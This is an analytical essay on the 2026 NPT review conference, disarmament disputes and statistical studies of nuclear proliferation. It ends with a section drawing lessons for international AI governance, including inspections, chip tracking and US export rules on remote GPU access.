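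Viet decided on 22 May not to put the draft to the conference, so no country had to block it in public. The American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the draft and accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed that too.

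The five nuclear powers argued about Iran, Ukraine and each other's arsenals, but they cooperated in weakening the section on disarmament. The UN's comparison of the first and last drafts shows how much had gone:

- the urgency of disarmament, and criticism of countries that are expanding or modernising their arsenals
- a successor to New START
- a halt to producing fissile material for weapons
- stronger wording on legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none
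- the principle that the indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons

The last of these deletions is the most revealing, because it concerns what the other members thought they were getting in 1995. The final draft asked the nuclear powers only for "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". Earlier drafts also had them presenting reports on their disarmament efforts at open sessions in every review cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) found that the final draft limited this to the next cycle and to a "private plenary". The large majority did succeed in keeping one passage that the United States had wanted to remove, which supported the test ban.

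The UN summary does not identify who requested each deletion. Flatoff and Kimball, who write for a group that campaigns for arms control, claim that the five acted together, but Chatham House gives the same account, and Elbahtimy says many delegates believed it.

The draft might have failed even without the dispute over Iran. Elbahtimy writes that by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the draft passed. The consensus rule made failure easy but does not fully explain it, because the 1985 conference reached agreement under the same rule. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor four years earlier, and the superpowers' arsenals were near their peak, but according to Chatham House the United States and the Soviet Union set their quarrels aside and helped broker the agreement. In 2026 the great powers put their own disputes first. Members also rejected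 a proposal to hold the next conference in 2030, so it will meet in 2031.

### Are the nuclear powers breaking Article VI?

*Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association, argues that none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be meeting its Article VI duty to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that countries must both pursue and conclude such negotiations, which strengthens the argument.

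The nuclear powers can answer that the article sets no deadline and that the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. In January 2026 there were an estimated 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. But that total includes some 2,400 retired warheads. About 9,745 were available for use, which Kristensen and Korda put at roughly 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI expects the total to start rising as well, because countries are dismantling old warheads more slowly and deploying new ones faster.

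The United States and Russia together own about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads, or roughly 8,100. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, those on long-range missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its compliance with the treaty in February 2023 but promised to keep to the warhead limits, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, there are no agreed limits on the two largest arsenals.

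American officials had real objections to New START. One, quoted in Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, complained that it left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. China has about 620 warheads and says that the United States and Russia must make cuts first. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. Still, letting the limits lapse did not bring China into negotiations, and the United States could have kept them for a year while it tried to do so.

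Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The five nuclear powers have held similar talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, as the association's director points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

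It is hard to see how a year with no negotiations meets Article VI's duty to negotiate in good faith. But the duty falls on all parties together, so each government can blame another, and no court or inspector decides who is right. Russia can point to its offer to keep the limits, the United States to its proposal for talks among all five, and China to the size of the other two countries' arsenals.

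### The ban treaty of 2017

Countries that had lost patience with the nuclear powers negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without them, and 122 governments voted for it in July 2017. It forbids its members to develop, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021 and has 75 parties. It is also harder to leave than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a member must give twelve months' notice instead of three and cannot leave while it is in an armed conflict.

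All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the ban treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the participating countries adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and agreed on a programme to help victims of nuclear tests.

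Consensus was easier there because the countries most likely to object had stayed away. A new treaty can avoid the vetoes in Article VIII, but it binds only the countries that join. No country that has nuclear weapons or relies on an ally's has joined the ban. The ban may still make nuclear weapons less respectable over time, but so far it has mainly shown how many governments are dissatisfied with the original bargain.

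### Submarine fuel

A country can take submarine fuel out of routine inspection because Article III applies safeguards only to "peaceful" activities, and in the 1960s several countries wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. The country must promise not to put the material in a weapon, but inspectors cannot check the material in the usual way.

This was a theoretical problem until Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS submarine partnership in 2021. Under a plan published in 2023, Australia is to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own with Britain. American and British naval reactors run on weapon-grade uranium, and each submarine carries many times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. Australia would be the first country without nuclear weapons to use the exemption.

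Australia is unlikely to cheat. It has an Additional Protocol, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the submarines. The reactors would arrive sealed, and removing the fuel would be difficult and hard to hide. The worry is that other countries might follow. Brazil is developing a nuclear submarine and enriches its own uranium, South Korea has American approval for its submarine plans, and Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors. A country that made its own fuel could use the exemption to keep highly enriched uranium away from inspectors for years.

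Members could close the gap by amending the treaty, but the United States and Britain could each veto an amendment. A review conference could at least set conditions for using the exemption. The 2022 draft only noted members' interest in the subject, and it was never adopted. The question is now before the IAEA, which is negotiating an arrangement with Australia that other countries will probably cite as a precedent.

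### Whether the failures matter

A failed review conference does not suspend the treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the 2026 meeting that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force. IAEA inspectors do not need a final document from the conference to do their work. In 2024, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of them under comprehensive agreements. No member has announced its withdrawal since North Korea did in 2003, even though the 2005 conference also failed. Chatham House is critical of the nuclear powers but calls the treaty's record on proliferation "impressive".

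Without amending the treaty, other bodies have also made many of the changes that review conferences could not. The IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, the exporters tightened their own rules, and the Security Council required every country to control sensitive exports.

Elbahtimy calls the argument that agreed documents are unnecessary "self-soothing". He thinks a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued acceptance and investment as well as its wording. He offers little direct evidence that the failed conferences have changed any government's nuclear policy, and judging by the inspection figures, the damage so far seems limited. But those smaller bodies can do little about disarmament. Making the Additional Protocol compulsory would also require the consent of countries such as Brazil, which saw the nuclear powers remove most of their own commitments from the 2026 draft.

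## What the cases and the statistics show about sharing and restraint

Diplomats at the review conferences argue mainly about which governments have kept their promises. The treaty can still limit the spread of nuclear weapons even if some governments break their promises, so judging its effect requires separate evidence. The table compares the main countries, other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, that built a bomb or alarmed others by seeming to want one.

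| Country | Source of the key technology | Treaty status | How others found out | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | French reactor and plutonium plant | Began before the treaty, never joined | American intelligence identified the site in 1960 | American visits that Israel controlled, then silence | Undeclared arsenal |
| India | Canadian reactor, American heavy water, its own reprocessing plant | Never joined | Its own test in 1974, after years of warnings | Stricter export rules, with an exemption in 2008 | About 190 warheads |
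| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs copied in the Netherlands | Never joined | Suspicious purchases in 1978 | American aid cut in 1979, restored during the Afghan war, cut again in 1990 | Tests in 1998 |
| South Africa | Its own enrichment method | Joined in 1991 | Long suspected, and its president confirmed it in 1993 | Fuel cutoffs and wider sanctions | Built six bombs and dismantled them |
| North Korea | Home-built reactor of a published British type, Soviet training | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 | American intelligence saw the reactor in 1982, and inspectors' samples exposed a false declaration in 1992 | A freeze from 1994 to 2002, UN sanctions from 2006 | About 60 warheads |
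| Iraq | Published science and European equipment | Member | Inspectors after the 1991 war | Israeli air raid in 1981, forced dismantling after 1991 | No bomb |
| Libya | The Khan network | Member | American and British intelligence | Seizure of a shipment during negotiations | Gave up its programme in 2003 |
| Iran | Centrifuges from the Khan network | Member | An exiled opposition group in 2002 | Sanctions, the 2015 deal, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb, but uranium that inspectors cannot account for |
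| South Korea | A reprocessing plant it tried to buy from France | Joined in 1975, during its programme | American officials, by 1975 | Threats to its reactor supplies, promises about American troops | Stopped in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Canadian research reactor | Joined in 1970 | American intelligence and IAEA inspectors, later an informer | Repeated American pressure | Stopped in 1988 |
| Argentina and Brazil | Their own enrichment methods, some German help for Brazil | Joined in 1995 and 1998 | Their own announcements in 1983 and 1987 | Mutual inspections from 1991 | No bomb |

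The five countries in the table that built nuclear weapons all did so outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. South Africa joined only when it was already dismantling its bombs, and North Korea tested its first one after leaving. As CSIS points out, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea comes closest to an exception, because it secretly separated plutonium while a member.

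This pattern would appear if the treaty worked, but also if governments set on a bomb declined to join, which India, Israel and Pakistan could do without breaking any promise under the treaty. The table is not enough to tell which explanation is right. It does show that staying outside the treaty did not commit a country to building a bomb, since Argentina and Brazil reached their agreement years before they joined.

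Inspections were only part of the reason treaty members' weapons programmes ended. A war stopped Iraq's, and Libya traded away equipment it could not operate. Scheinman (2021), a former American non-proliferation envoy, credits American diplomatic pressure with an "outsized role" in South Korea and Taiwan. Ordinary inspections also uncovered few of the programmes. They detected North Korea's false declaration and found useful clues in Taiwan, but intelligence agencies, exiles, a war or the government itself revealed the others.

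The countries also differ in what they obtained from abroad. None of the five that built bombs made its first bomb material in a commercial power station. North Korea called its Yongbyon reactor a power plant, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reports that satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to it. Nuclear sharing can mean anything from a training course to a reprocessing plant, and statistical studies disagree partly because they count different things.

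### Whether sharing raises the risk

Most of these studies use data on country-years, each covering one country in one year. For each, the researcher records whether the country had received nuclear help, whether it was pursuing weapons, and other facts that might matter, such as its wealth and its enemies. Pursuit means serious steps towards a weapon, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use. Only exploring the idea does not count.

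Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. The link held even for help that exporters considered harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

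The likely explanation is cost. Holdren argued in 1983 that a country with a nuclear industry might build a bomb in response to a threat that would not have led it to start from nothing. But agreements are an imperfect measure of help, because many come to nothing. Miller found that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Luxembourg and New Zealand, signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to collect technology.

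In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied a much narrower category, which he calls sensitive assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapon-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It excludes training, research reactors and power stations. By his count, twelve countries had received such assistance by 2000. After allowing for industry, wealth, rivalries and alliances, he found that recipients were about eight times as likely as other countries to acquire the bomb at any given time. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, recipients were about four times as likely to succeed.

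The eightfold figure is very rough because so few countries have ever built a bomb. The margin of error in Kroenig's model runs from about twofold to about 28-fold. Only three of his twelve recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had built a bomb by 2000, when his data end. A country's own industry mattered even more. Countries that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about thirty times as likely to get the bomb as countries below that level. Still, the link between sensitive assistance and getting the bomb is easy to believe, because most such assistance supplies bomb material or the means to make it.

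The technical aid that the IAEA gives its members is the form of sharing closest to what Article IV promises. Miller cites a 2014 study by Brown and Kaplow, who found that countries receiving IAEA aid on the fuel cycle were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. This result is awkward for the IAEA, whose other main job is inspection. But the finding has the same weakness as Fuhrmann's, because a government may ask for help with fuel technology when it is already considering a bomb.

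Miller asked whether nuclear power stations have the same effect. He found that 28 countries had power reactors operating or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Argentina is the only country counted as starting a weapons programme with a power reactor already running, and historians doubt that it ever wanted a weapon. There are still good reasons to expect an effect, since a power programme produces engineers and plutonium, creates a nuclear bureaucracy that may lobby for a weapon, and gives a government an excuse to buy fuel plants.

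Miller then compared the chance that a country would start pursuing weapons in a given year between 1954 and 2000.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance with one | Yearly chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17 percent | 0.25 percent |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51 percent | 0.20 percent |

If only operating reactors count, countries with nuclear power started weapons programmes slightly less often than other countries. If reactors under construction count too, they started them more than twice as often. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, although the second comes fairly close. Both comparisons rest on very few cases. There were four new weapons programmes in the 780 country-years with a reactor operating or under construction (0.51 percent), and eleven in the other 5,418.

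A single case can therefore change the result. Miller counts Iran as a country whose energy programme came before its weapons programme, although the weapons work began while work on the Bushehr reactor was halted during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the apparent extra risk shrinks and is no longer close to statistically significant.

Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could make a bomb easier to build with or without the reactors. To allow for this, Miller ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of other factors. The effect of an energy programme was not significant in any of them, and in seven the estimated odds of pursuing a bomb were slightly lower for countries with a programme. In one of the other two, which allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were 40 percent higher for those countries.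 Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven in the same model.

An energy programme made no clear difference to success either. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that pursued weapons while they had an energy programme got the bomb, as did three of the eight that pursued weapons without one. Miller counts North Korea among the eight. If the power reactor begun there under the Agreed Framework counts as an energy programme, the figures become five of ten with a programme and two of seven without.

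Miller thinks that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Power stations attract attention, and most need imported fuel that suppliers can cut off. Among countries pursuing weapons, the United States imposed sanctions in 29 percent of the country-years with a nuclear energy programme and about 9 percent of those without. American intelligence also underestimated weapons programmes less often in countries with nuclear power, in about 15 percent of its declassified assessments compared with 52 percent for other countries.

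However, the intelligence agencies were right about equally often for countries with and without nuclear power. They overestimated the progress of countries with nuclear power in 48 percent of assessments, compared with 15 percent for countries without it. Nuclear power seems mainly to make outsiders more suspicious, which restrains a government only if those outsiders act on their suspicion.

Civilian nuclear programmes gave some countries reasons not to pursue weapons. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials favoured accepting American demands, because nuclear power would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden's reactors used American heavy water, and using them to make plutonium for bombs would have gone against the spirit of its agreement with Washington. In Japan, the nuclear industry opposed even considering a bomb after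 North Korea's 2006 test, because this might have endangered its reprocessing plans. American pressure failed with India and Pakistan, because the United States waived its sanctions when it had other priorities.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest, because Fuhrmann counts agreements and Miller counts power reactors. Miller lists seven countries that have pursued weapons since 1954 without an energy programme. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, signed nuclear power agreements at some point but never began a power reactor. If the agreements came before the pursuit of weapons, these countries would support Fuhrmann's link between help and weapons, while weakening any link between power stations and weapons. Both findings could be correct if training and small reactors bring a country closer to a bomb, while a commercial power station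 mostly makes it more dependent on suppliers.

Miller found no significant effect, but his tests could easily have missed a real increase in risk because the data include so few new programmes. He acknowledges that their statistical power is limited. The restraint he describes may not last, because it relied heavily on the United States as a supplier. When he wrote in 2017, American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia dominated the market. He thinks Washington could use trade, aid and military protection as leverage instead, but does not regard this as guaranteed.

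Nuclear power may also contribute to latency. Miller cites data on 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities but did not acquire weapons, 15 of which had nuclear energy programmes. He points out that a country with only the ability to build a bomb cannot start a nuclear war. But such a country could still build a bomb with little warning, as Japan could.

The treaty's promise of sharing is hard to blame for any existing arsenal. The evidence of danger is strongest for transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology and weapon designs. Four of the twelve countries Kroenig lists as recipients of such help now have nuclear weapons, but none of the four got the help through open trade as a treaty member. The Soviet Union helped China and France helped Israel before the treaty existed, Pakistan never joined, and North Korea dealt secretly with the Khan network. Article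 IV probably did more to spread latency than arsenals, by helping members train specialists and defend their right to have fuel plants.

### Whether the treaty restrains its members

The statistical evidence on restraint is also divided. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's summary of 13 earlier studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to proliferate, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

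All of these studies face the problem that countries choose whether to join the treaty. Suppose that, out of 100 countries, ten wanted the bomb and the other 90 joined the treaty. Only non-members would then build bombs, even though the treaty had not changed any government's mind. A simple comparison of members with non-members would make the treaty look completely effective.

Self-selection can also make the treaty look worse than it is. South Korea and apparently North Korea joined mainly to obtain reactors, and Iraq stayed in to deceive the inspectors. Such countries raise the number of weapons programmes among members, although the treaty did not create their ambitions and may have made them harder to achieve. A new government can inherit membership in a treaty it would not have joined, as Iran's did from the Shah, and then find that leaving would reveal too much about its plans.

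In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, and compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members, almost six times as high. These percentages are not comparable with Miller's, which cover only the start of a programme and do not come from matched countries.

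When CSIS reviewed the research in 2021, it considered this the most credible statistical answer available but suspected that no such study could settle the question. Matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb tries to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but the most obvious one, how much a government wanted the bomb, could well be large enough.

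Because of secrecy, researchers also have to estimate when programmes began and ended. There are so few cases that changing one date or reclassifying one country can alter the findings, as happens with North Korea in Miller's comparison.

The case histories help because they sometimes reveal what a government wanted. The treaty was an obstacle for South Korea's rulers, who wanted at least the option of a bomb, but in Sweden it mainly reinforced a decision that was already close. The treaty has probably had some restraining effect, but a sixfold difference probably overstates it.

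### Enforcement by the great powers

Comparing members with non-members may also miss part of what the treaty does. There are two familiar explanations for why countries comply with it. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain that most countries accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the other, it is a cartel in which the United States and the Soviet Union forced weaker countries to go without the bomb. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that each explanation is incomplete without the other.

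They argue that a superpower can threaten or pay off a few determined governments, but not dozens at once, so it can enforce the rules only if most countries comply willingly. Those countries have more reason to comply if they expect someone to stop the rest. The superpowers also had to act together, they add, because if the United States had restrained its allies while the Soviet Union let its own allies acquire nuclear weapons, Washington would have borne the burden of restraining its allies and faced more nuclear-armed opponents.

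Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the superpowers' experience with France and China, which became harder to manage as allies once they had the bomb. The identical drafts of the treaty that the two superpowers presented in 1967 fit their theory, as does the later American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. Coe and Vaynman also find support in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke its rules.

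If they are right, the treaty has reduced proliferation more than most statistical studies suggest. Non-members could also benefit from knowing that the great powers would stop their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons, and could expect pressure themselves. A study that compares members with non-members would miss any restraint that both groups share.

In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China caused the change in policy. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to the growth of the Soviet arsenal. He argues that once each superpower could destroy the other, both had reason to reduce tensions in Europe and keep nuclear weapons under central control. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald finds the theory convincing for a world with two superpowers but asks what will happen if the United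 States can no longer sustain enforcement or if China does not want to cooperate.

Bell et al. (2023) put more emphasis on the United States alone. They attribute the success of its non-proliferation policy to its military, economic and nuclear-industrial power, and to agreement between its political parties, which made its promises credible over the long term. Such agreement between the parties has become harder to achieve, as the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran showed.

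Cooperation between the great powers has weakened too. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that their rivalry is eroding the system their cooperation once supported. Russia and China, which allowed sanctions on Iran in 2006, now oppose action against it. By Coe and Vaynman's theory, this change should worry the treaty's supporters more than a failed review conference, because it affects what happens to countries that break the rules.

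### Why governments sometimes hide violations

Enforcement usually begins when someone reveals a violation, but a government that discovers one may prefer to keep it secret. The news could frighten the violator's neighbours into starting their own programmes. It could also lead more distant countries to believe that cheating is common and would therefore bring them less disgrace.

A government that knows about a violation has most reason to stay silent when it cannot stop the programme and expects other countries to copy it. If it can stop the programme, publicity is more useful because it adds to the pressure and reassures the violator's neighbours. If no other country is likely to copy the violation, secrecy achieves little and may cause embarrassment later.

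American policy towards Israel fits this reasoning well. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and could not be made to give it up. American officials feared that Arab countries would seek Soviet nuclear protection or bombs of their own, and that other countries would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel had not joined the treaty, but the officials worried that its example would weaken the rule for everyone.

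That summer Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear weapons secret. Israel would not test or announce them, and Nixon probably promised in return to stop pressing it to join the treaty.

The United States handled South Korea differently because it expected to succeed there. It consulted the countries that might supply the programme, and its officials leaked information to newspapers. It also revealed what it knew about Brazil, although it doubted that Brazil would give in. Of Brazil's neighbours, Argentina was the most likely to respond, and the two countries had been reassuring each other.

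Some cases are harder to explain this way. The war in Afghanistan gave the United States a simpler reason to play down Pakistan's programme, which it had already discussed with European governments in 1979. The United States may have stayed silent about Iraq in the 1980s partly out of ignorance. A 1983 CIA report, quoted by Miller, found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there.

Keeping violations secret can damage the treaty even if the secret never gets out. Once governments suspect that the United States is hiding some violations, they can no longer take its silence as a sign that their neighbours are complying, and some may arm themselves against programmes that do not exist. The IAEA has less freedom to keep such secrets because its Board consists of governments with different allies and interests. Its findings of compliance are therefore more reassuring, but it may also publicly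 report a violation that no one can reverse, which is when a government acting alone would have most reason to stay silent.

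## What the nuclear record suggests for agreements on AI

Many proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement start from the nuclear system. Companies train the most capable AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A model that speeds up drug research may also help someone make a toxin, so AI is dual-use much as a reactor is. Some researchers also fear that people could lose control of a far more capable model, a danger with no close nuclear counterpart.

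### Proposals borrowed from the nuclear system

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, an American AI company, called for an oversight body similar to the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model. Such a body would set safety standards, inspect data centres and report violations, and governments would decide how to respond.

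Other proposals treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could halt dangerous training runs worldwide. Governments would register advanced chips, cap their production and require sellers to check who their customers are. Unlike fissile material, the chips could also have built-in locks that stop them from running when a licence expires or a training run passes a set number of calculations.

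Some proposals for AI also copy the treaty's exchange of restraint for benefits. Hatz describes a plan called "Chips for Peace", modelled on Atoms for Peace, in which member countries would regulate their most capable models, share the benefits widely and together deny chips to countries that stayed out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) applies the same exchange to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A missed report or an unexplained pattern of computing would trigger closer scrutiny, and a first violation would have to be corrected.

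A lot would depend on what the members shared. The most dangerous nuclear sharing involved enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the recipient could keep using. Dependence on imported fuel made South Korea and Taiwan easier to restrain. Access to an AI model over the internet resembles fuel, because the supplier can cut it off, while chips and published weights are more like a reprocessing plant. But a country that relies on access may fear losing it, as Iran did with foreign fuel, and so build its own models.

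### What studies of the analogy conclude

According to Hatz, most studies that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and AI changes faster than international bodies do. Governments also have no shared experience of AI comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed everyone the danger of nuclear weapons.

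Hatz nevertheless considers the comparison useful because it supplies a developed vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between great powers and shows which policies are likely to fail. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. This last benefit is the weakest, since a proposal can be respectable and still have no chance of working. The review included only works that studied a nuclear case or theory closely and made recommendations for AI, so most of the writers it covered had probably already decided that the comparison was worth making.

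Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would see an AI agreement the same way if it locked in one country's lead. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. This fits the theory that the treaty worked through superpower collusion. It also implies that designing an AI inspectorate will achieve little until the United States and China both want one.

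*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five sets of security agreements and concludes that inspection is essential. Its strongest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' commercial secrets. The comparison supports inspection, but inspectors can still miss a weapons programme, as they did in Iraq.

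### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a more general explanation of which technologies governments can limit by agreement. Nearly every military technology is related to civilian technology, so being dual-use does not alone rule out an agreement. They argue that two other properties matter. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, the parties need close inspection to detect cheating. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If it is deeply integrated, inspectors checking one thing will learn about many others, and governments will refuse to let them in.

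Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses. An enrichment plant looks the same whether it serves reactors or bombs, so the treaty needed inspectors. Governments could accept intrusive visits because the plant is separate from most of the economy, and inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or banks. In the late Cold War, civilian and military spacecraft were also hard to tell apart, but they were widely used. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the United States would not open its space systems to Soviet inspectors. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

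Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on AI to be as difficult as agreements on spacecraft. Military and civilian models run on the same chips, and the difference between them may lie deep in the software. AI is also spreading through both the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector with enough access to detect a violation would also see many secrets. They suggest that governments limit harmful behaviour instead of the technology, although they recognise that other countries could then respond only after the damage was done.

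A technology can become easier to monitor. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused the inspections that the Americans wanted. By the 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in silos that satellites could recognise, and the two countries agreed on limits that did not require inspectors. Governments might similarly make AI easier to monitor by requiring companies to do their largest training runs at separate, registered sites.

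In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the theory to these large groups of chips and finds that they "sit uneasily" between the easy and the hard cases. Their size and power use make them visible, but the same site may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes. Daley therefore considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size but could still carry them out. Even this could create a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads each side to limit what it reveals, the remaining uncertainty leads the other to demand more access, and that demand increases the fear of spying.

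Governments cannot determine by measurement alone how much uncertainty about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that August did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only what is easy to check.

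### Chips as the new fissile material

Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from factory to data centre, and in the worst case could halt production. By contrast, at least five countries could supply nuclear technology by the late 1950s. A secret bomb programme also needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, while large training runs take thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small town.

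An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows how buyers can get round controls on a scarce material. The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent access to chips in other countries over the internet. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the older restrictions.

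According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia that researchers use as a standard of comparison, scores about 15,800:

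12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

A site with 760 chips is far too small for satellites to find reliably, so the rule depends on companies' records and on what sellers know about their customers. American law had the same weakness when a Pakistani buyer tried to get special steel for centrifuges in 1987. The new rule does at least cover data centres that change customers after the chips arrive. Existing suppliers of Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

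The November rule is a supplier control, like the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, except that a single government wrote it. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence where an American company in Malaysia does not. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained about this kind of unequal treatment since the 1960s, but they could cite Article IV, and countries importing chips have no equivalent treaty provision.

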